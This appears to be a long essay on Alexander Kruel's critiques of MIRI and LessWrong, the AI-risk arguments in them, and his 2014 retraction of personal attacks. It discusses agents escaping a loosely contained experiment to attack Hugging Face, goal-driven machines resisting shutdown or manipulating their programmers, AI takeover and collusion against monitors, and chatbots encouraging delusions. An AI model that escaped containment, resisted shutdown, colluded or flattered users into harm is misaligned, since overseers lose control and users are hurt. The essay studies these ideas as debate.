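The bigger change since 2010 is that hardly anyone confines AI. Companies sell agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software and the internet, and these are useful largely because they can reach things outside their own computer. Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* discusses attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that resulted from OpenAI's experiments in the summer of 2026. Newport points out that millions of software developers use agents every day with few problems. He blames OpenAI for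 adding dangerous features, removing restrictions and releasing the agents into a poorly contained environment.

Newport may well be right that superintelligence had nothing to do with the escape. But Kruel's question assumed that the AI would start out confined, whereas OpenAI's agents got out because of how people had set up the experiment, without having to persuade anyone to release them.

Part of Kruel's question remains open, because an AI that can break into computers can't necessarily control the physical world. An AI runs on chips and electricity, and at present people make the chips and repair the power lines. If it killed everyone before it had robots to do this work, it would soon stop working. A sudden massacre is therefore less plausible than a period in which the AI depends on people and has reasons to keep them cooperative. Kraus adds that companies could use other models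 to check an AI's messages and memory for signs of malice, and that billions of capable agents might oppose a takeover by any one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people can't steer one such system, they can't steer the others, and that the agents might collude instead.

### The "dumb superintelligence" objection

Suppose someone asks a powerful machine to add one and one, and its only goal is to be as certain as possible that its answer is right. After one calculation it is 99.9999 percent certain. A chip fault might have spoiled the result, so it checks the answer on a second computer and becomes 99.99999 percent certain. Each further computer adds a little certainty, and nothing in the goal counts against taking one. People who might switch the machine off reduce that certainty, so it has a reason to stop them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-driven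 systems would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off unless their makers took special precautions. One reader referred Kruel to Omohundro's paper.

Based on how real engineering works, Kruel expected an AI to learn what it could "while staying in scope of its resources". He said that its makers would have to give it any further ambition deliberately, which would be much harder than limiting it. A pocket calculator, for example, stops once it has an answer instead of working to become more certain of it, and its designers didn't have to solve a philosophical problem to make it stop.

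The example depends on an odd goal. If the machine is told to answer as soon as it is 99.99 percent sure, it stops after the first calculation. (A machine that tried to maximise its chance of having obeyed this instruction would raise the original problem again.) So Kruel was right that dangerous ambition doesn't follow from intelligence alone. But there may be other reasons to expect ambitious machines. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out that case before criticising it. The case includes the claims that goal-directed machines are likely to be economically valuable and that training may produce them even if nobody intends it.

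Richard Loosemore, one of the researchers Kruel interviewed, argued that an AI that misunderstood its makers badly enough to do something monstrous would be too confused to become powerful. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) attacks an example from a text by Muehlhauser, in which a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, so it's odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

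The programmers could also add code that makes the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky had replied that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check first would do that without checking. The answer depends on whether checking is a rule the machine has to follow or just another score it tries to raise.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument on LessWrong, and Kruel was among those who argued with him in the comments. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand a wish better than the person making it, but argued that it wouldn't necessarily want what that person wants. Programmers have to write the machine's goals before it is clever enough to work out what they meant. Later it may fully understand that they made a mistake but have no reason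 to correct it, because it judges every change by the goals it already has. A reply to Loosemore on LessWrong, in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, applies this to a machine that puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs and carries on even though it listens to their protests and believes them.

Bensinger was right that a machine could understand people without caring about them, as con artists do with their victims. But his reply does less to show how likely that is, and it assumes that programmers write the goals by hand, which Loosemore disputed. Loosemore thought MIRI had in mind machines with explicit goals, written as logical statements, that never doubted their own conclusions. He preferred designs in which a huge number of weak constraints shape behaviour together, so that no single error matters much. He noted that no system of the logical kind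 had human-level intelligence, while about seven billion people were examples of the kind he preferred.

One LessWrong reader doubted that the errors would be independent. If a thousand constraints each fail 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that most fail at once is practically zero, but if they all fail for the same reason, it's 10 percent. A model that learned all its constraints from the same training could easily have them fail together.

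### What current models do

Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's design than to the one he criticised, because their goals aren't written as logical statements. They also usually understand what people mean. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes them as "essentially safe-ish genies that do what you intend", and concludes that MIRI should have become more optimistic. MIRI's side answered that the argument had always been about getting an AI to care about human values, and that understanding them proved nothing. Barnett replied that the models also carry out instructions as intended. That behaviour should count as some evidence, even if nobody knows what produces it or whether it would last in a much more capable model.

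Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) points out that the major benchmarks measure what AI can do, but none measures whether it does what the user meant. Someone who sends a friend for coffee doesn't need to explain that they don't want unbrewed beans or a drink stolen from another customer. The proposed coefficient would measure how far an AI departs from unspoken assumptions like these.

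Models sometimes act against their makers' wishes. Kraus mentions chatbots that occasionally encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts. No company wants this, and a chatbot asked in the abstract whether it should do so will probably say no.

This counts a little against Loosemore, since a system without hand-written goals can still do harm that its makers would have ruled out. He could answer that these are lapses by machines that aren't very powerful, whereas he denied that a superintelligence would carry out a monstrous plan. The Hugging Face attacks partly support Kruel. He expected that making a machine dangerously ambitious would take deliberate work, and on Cal Newport's account OpenAI did add the dangerous features itself. But Kruel thought this made dangerous machines unlikely, and a company may have its own reasons for removing the limits.

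The chatbots support Bensinger's argument less than they seem to. In his argument, the machine knows that its makers don't want what it is doing and does it anyway. A chatbot that encourages a delusion may have failed to detect that the user was deluded. His argument would fit a case in which the model had plenty of signs of the delusion and still encouraged it. The cause could be more ordinary than a desire to keep people in jars, such as training that rewarded the model more for pleasing people than for contradicting them.

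## How the criticism was received, withdrawn and used

In November 2014 Kruel tried to end the quarrel with a LessWrong post, *Breaking the vicious cycle*. He wrote that he didn't enjoy posting controversial things about MIRI and LessWrong, that the debate was turning into a flame war, and that it was bad for his health. He offered to publish MIRI's replies above any post on his blog, whatever their length or content. If nobody at MIRI wanted to read all his posts, the institute could write one general statement instead. He had made a very similar offer in 2011.

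Kruel admitted that his posts very likely misrepresented people, but denied ever doing so deliberately. He said he had written most of them in a great hurry, often because he felt he had to answer somebody. That is believable, since in 2012 he guessed that he had read only about thirty of LessWrong's posts, and it makes dishonesty less likely.

The offer would have let readers of Kruel's blog see each criticism together with its reply, something LessWrong's own list had never provided for his work. One commenter thought MIRI should be doing this anyway. The commenter argued that MIRI's claims sounded like crackpottery to outsiders, so its official documents should link to the most convincing criticisms and answer them there. A reporter who came across Kruel's blog would then find the answers too.

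Several other commenters advised MIRI to ignore the offer. They said an official reply would treat Kruel as the institute's equal or just start another round of the same debate. Nobody from MIRI wrote an official counterstatement in the thread, and Kruel ended up removing criticism instead of publishing answers to it, which was worse for anyone who wanted to know whether he had been right.

### How MIRI and LessWrong replied

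Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, said he wasn't sure he wanted counterclaims on Kruel's blog. He described Kruel's work as "an uneven mix" of fairly reasonable criticism, deliberate straw men and largely irrelevant attacks on character, such as bringing up embarrassing things Yudkowsky had written at sixteen. He wished that Kruel were more consistently constructive, as many of MIRI's other critics were. He had hesitated to say even this, because he didn't want Kruel to feel misrepresented and start defending himself again.

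Kruel had a page of Yudkowsky quotations on his blog. In response to the complaint that they were old, he said that only two dated from before 2004 and that those were the least outrageous. He also defended having such a page, because Yudkowsky was influential and asked the public for money. A reader suggested dating every quotation, leaving out old mailing-list posts, and noting when the author had since disowned a statement. These rules seem sensible, and a page that followed them would have been a lot less damaging, but a collection of someone's worst remarks still wouldn't show whether his argument about AI was sound.

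Yudkowsky offered Kruel a choice between what he called an update and a hostile ceasefire. For an update, Kruel would put a note at the top of all his blog posts saying that he regretted them and that Yudkowsky was honest and meant no harm. Yudkowsky would then treat him as if they were starting from scratch. For a ceasefire, Kruel would delete his site, leave all related discussions and never mention MIRI or Yudkowsky again, and Yudkowsky would stop mentioning him. If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would feel free to tell people that Kruel had been carrying on a "one-sided vendetta".

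Some readers thought this went too far. One compared the proposed note to a Stalinist self-criticism. Another thought Kruel had produced much of the least helpful criticism of MIRI, but still found parts of the reply unnecessarily hostile and said the only response Kruel needed was "Good".

Yudkowsky's original demand for a note on every post was excessive. Kruel pointed out that his blog also had posts about photography and mathematics, where an apology to Yudkowsky would baffle people. By his estimate, much less than 1 percent of what he had published there concerned Yudkowsky, MIRI or LessWrong. Yudkowsky agreed that a note on the relevant posts would be enough, and said he would not speak ill of Kruel unless he saw new evidence that something had gone wrong. The two settled on much milder terms than the ones that had shocked people.

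Other LessWrong users were angrier than Muehlhauser. One said that Kruel had spent years insulting people for having different opinions, without finding any dishonesty in what they did. Another was puzzled that Kruel's score on the forum was in the thousands, with about 75 percent of the votes positive, since an abusive user should have done worse. Other users answered that most of his comments on LessWrong were good, or at least polite, and that he kept his worst remarks for his own blog and other sites. That would also explain why people in the thread described him so differently.

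### What he removed and what he kept

Over the course of the discussion Kruel made these changes:

- He deleted the page of quotations and a post about Yudkowsky's personality, and apologised for the offence they had caused.
- He deleted a post called "Why you should be wary of the Singularity Institute", another that put words in the institute's mouth, and his recent comments on Reddit.
- He retitled a post that had accused the institute of brainwashing people. It became "The Singularity Institute: How They Convince You".
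- He deleted further posts and edited others so that they no longer named Yudkowsky, MIRI or LessWrong, apart from an occasional link.
- He added a note of regret to the page about himself, using a slightly altered version of Yudkowsky's wording.

Kruel kept his general posts about AI risk. He also kept the interviews with researchers, which even one of his harshest critics didn't want him to delete. This critic had given Kruel a short list of the pages he found most offensive and promised never to discuss Kruel again if they were removed. Kruel dealt with every item, and the critic thanked him and repeated the promise. The specific list worked much better than an open invitation to MIRI to write whatever it liked.

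In the note on his blog, Kruel called Yudkowsky "a decent and honest person with no ill intent" and said that a one-sided selection of quotations can make anybody look terrible. He was retracting the selective quotation and any suggestion of bad faith, but he didn't mention the intelligence explosion, donations or any other argument.

The retitled post carried a different note, drafted by another LessWrong user. In it, Kruel regretted the venom and personal attacks and said he might well have misrepresented people, but added, "I do not automatically repudiate my arguments and factual points." He told one critic that he was willing to delete posts because they offended people, lacked rigour or might contain mistakes, "not because the arguments are necessarily wrong".

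Elsewhere in the thread, he said he found many of MIRI's beliefs absurd and called an intelligence explosion within minutes an extraordinary claim. But he now thought less of his own posts. He was uncomfortable that people had written to praise them, because he had never meant them to settle anyone's opinion of MIRI as a thorough review by GiveWell might. He was also annoyed that some readers took his post as a confession that everything he had written was wrong.

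Kruel admitted that MIRI's way of reasoning had always influenced him. For years he had wondered whether he should stop criticising the institute, in case the wrong person read his posts and a future galactic civilisation suffered for it. This worry was another example of Pascal's mugging. Kruel had good reason to distrust it, because if critics gave in to it, the institutes with the most extravagant claims would get the least criticism.

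Where the edits replaced MIRI or Yudkowsky with "AI risk advocates", readers could no longer look up who had made a claim and check whether Kruel had described it fairly. One commenter found the new wording more disingenuous than the old. Kruel answered that many of the remaining posts had never mentioned MIRI or LessWrong.

Kruel went on to write a newsletter, *Axis of Ordinary*. Unless he has said there or elsewhere that he changed his mind about AI risk, the 2014 truce doesn't show that he did. He had agreed to stop adding anything negative to discussions of MIRI and LessWrong, so his later silence about them isn't evidence either way.

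### What happened to the index

The index of critiques survived, at least for a while, and Kruel didn't mention it among his deletions. He did delete a separate page he called a "mockery index", which he had distanced himself from in a disclaimer some months earlier. Because the names are similar, someone could easily think he had taken down the list of critiques.

One reader of *Breaking the vicious cycle* told Kruel that all his MIRI material was on one page, so he could delete that page and leave the rest of his site alone. The reader probably meant the index, but deleting a page of links wouldn't have removed the posts. Kruel went through the posts one at a time.

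The best evidence that the index survived is *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (Vinding 2017). "Foom" is LessWrong slang for a hard takeoff, and Magnus Vinding is a writer who doubts there will be one. His only entry under Kruel's name is "AI Risk Critiques: Index (links to many articles)", which confirms the later title suggested by the web address from around 2015. Vinding kept updating his list until November 2023, so he may have added the entry after 2017. He doesn't say how many of the links still worked.

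The surviving version must have differed from the one Kruel posted in 2012. He deleted several posts about the institute that, judging by their titles, he had probably listed. With those gone and names edited out of others, the index was probably shorter and more about AI than about the people worried by it, which would fit the new title.

### Who read Kruel, and what they used

Most of the evidence of Kruel's influence concerns his blog as a whole. One LessWrong user said they had discovered the forum less than a year earlier and been "to some extent hypnotized" by it. After a few weeks the user searched for criticism and found Kruel's blog and RationalWiki. Reading them restored the user's normal scepticism, and the user was also reassured that LessWrong hadn't banned one of its loudest critics. The user stayed on the forum but read it more carefully. Kruel had said in 2010 that he wanted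 to help people without expertise to think twice, and his blog helped this user do so.

The reader who had called much of Kruel's criticism unhelpful also said it had prompted ideas for improving MIRI and LessWrong, such as publishing more and gaining more conventional academic status. MIRI did begin to publish more technical research in these years, and another commenter said this had moved them from highly sceptical of MIRI to moderately approving. But Karnofsky and others had also complained about MIRI's record, and nobody in the thread showed that Kruel had caused the change. A harsher commenter thought his biggest effect was probably wasting everyone's time.

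The most concrete reported effect was on a doctoral student who used Yudkowsky's ideas in a thesis. The student said that people had looked Yudkowsky up, found the "crazy quotes", and advised against citing him, and that working around this took a month or two. The student knew that at least one of these people had found Kruel's material.

The student later commented that things in applied ethics hadn't improved as much as expected since the deletions. Part of the extra work, the student added, had come from relating the thesis to the work of Nick Agar, a philosopher in the same field who had written on the same issue. So Kruel's page did some harm, but less than the student first thought. The harm was also rather pointless, because the page discouraged people from citing Yudkowsky's ideas without giving them any reason to think the ideas were wrong.

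RationalWiki's editors called Kruel's site a popular reference on Roko's basilisk. People who came for that story may never have opened the index or read about conjunctive arguments.

Academic use of his arguments is easier to trace, though there isn't much of it. In the 2021 survey, Yampolskiy used Kruel's *Four arguments against AI risks* to represent the objection that an AI is not "pulled at random" from all possible minds. Kruel argued that AI comes out of research and development, where each new generation has to be better than rival products at understanding what people mean and doing it, or it won't survive testing and the market. This is a direct answer to Yudkowsky's "antipredictions" about what a machine would want.

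Yampolskiy replied that better doesn't mean perfect or even great, as the poor quality of almost all existing software shows. That's true, but bad software mostly sells because people can live with its faults, and Kruel could say that customers would notice if a product tried to kill them. A stronger reply is that customers can only reject faults that show up in time. If an AI behaves well while it is weak, buyers will prefer it to its rivals and learn nothing about what it would do with more power. Kruel's argument is a good reason to expect AI to be helpful in ordinary use, but a much weaker reason to expect this in situations that no customer has tested.

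These citations are to individual posts, which Yampolskiy could have found without the index. Vinding's entry is the only clear case of a later sceptic recommending the index itself. His endorsement was fairly modest, since he wrote that he didn't necessarily agree with everything on his list but thought each entry made at least some good points.

### Later lists

Vinding started his list because of an imbalance that Kruel would have recognised. People who think AI will suddenly take off write whole books about it, while people who doubt it tend to think other subjects matter more, so they write an essay or a few blog posts and move on. Unless someone collects these scattered pieces, most readers will see only one side. Vinding's collection is much broader than a list of one man's posts, but it leans heavily towards Robin Hanson, who wrote nearly forty of its items. It also includes both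 older lists, Kruel's and LessWrong's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion*.

The EA Forum set up a topic page on "AI risk skepticism" in December 2020 (EA Forum, 2020). It recommends only a few sources, including a talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel and an interview with Hanson. A user added Vinding's list in July 2022, so a reader can still reach Kruel's index in two steps if the last link works, though probably few do. A short page with a few good recommendations is more useful to a beginner than a hundred links in no particular order.

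Some people collect objections in order to refute them. In 2023, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean published a second, longer survey that sorted sceptical views by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", a classification that assumes the views are mistaken. Kruel had the opposite bias, but his index was obviously not a neutral survey.

More recently, Elias's *Reading List* separated intuitive arguments from formal ones. The formal ones include papers from AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and replace loose words like "superintelligence" with concepts from fields such as neuroscience and the mathematics of systems that change over time. This tries to address the old complaint that both sides argued about machines they had never properly defined.

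Nearly all of these lists are about AI and include MIRI only as one source of arguments. An exception is a 2020 LessWrong question that asked for critiques of MIRI's research agenda and received an answer from a MIRI employee. Kruel had offered the institute space for its replies six years earlier, but the offer was much harder to accept because the space was on his own blog and the offer followed years of insults.
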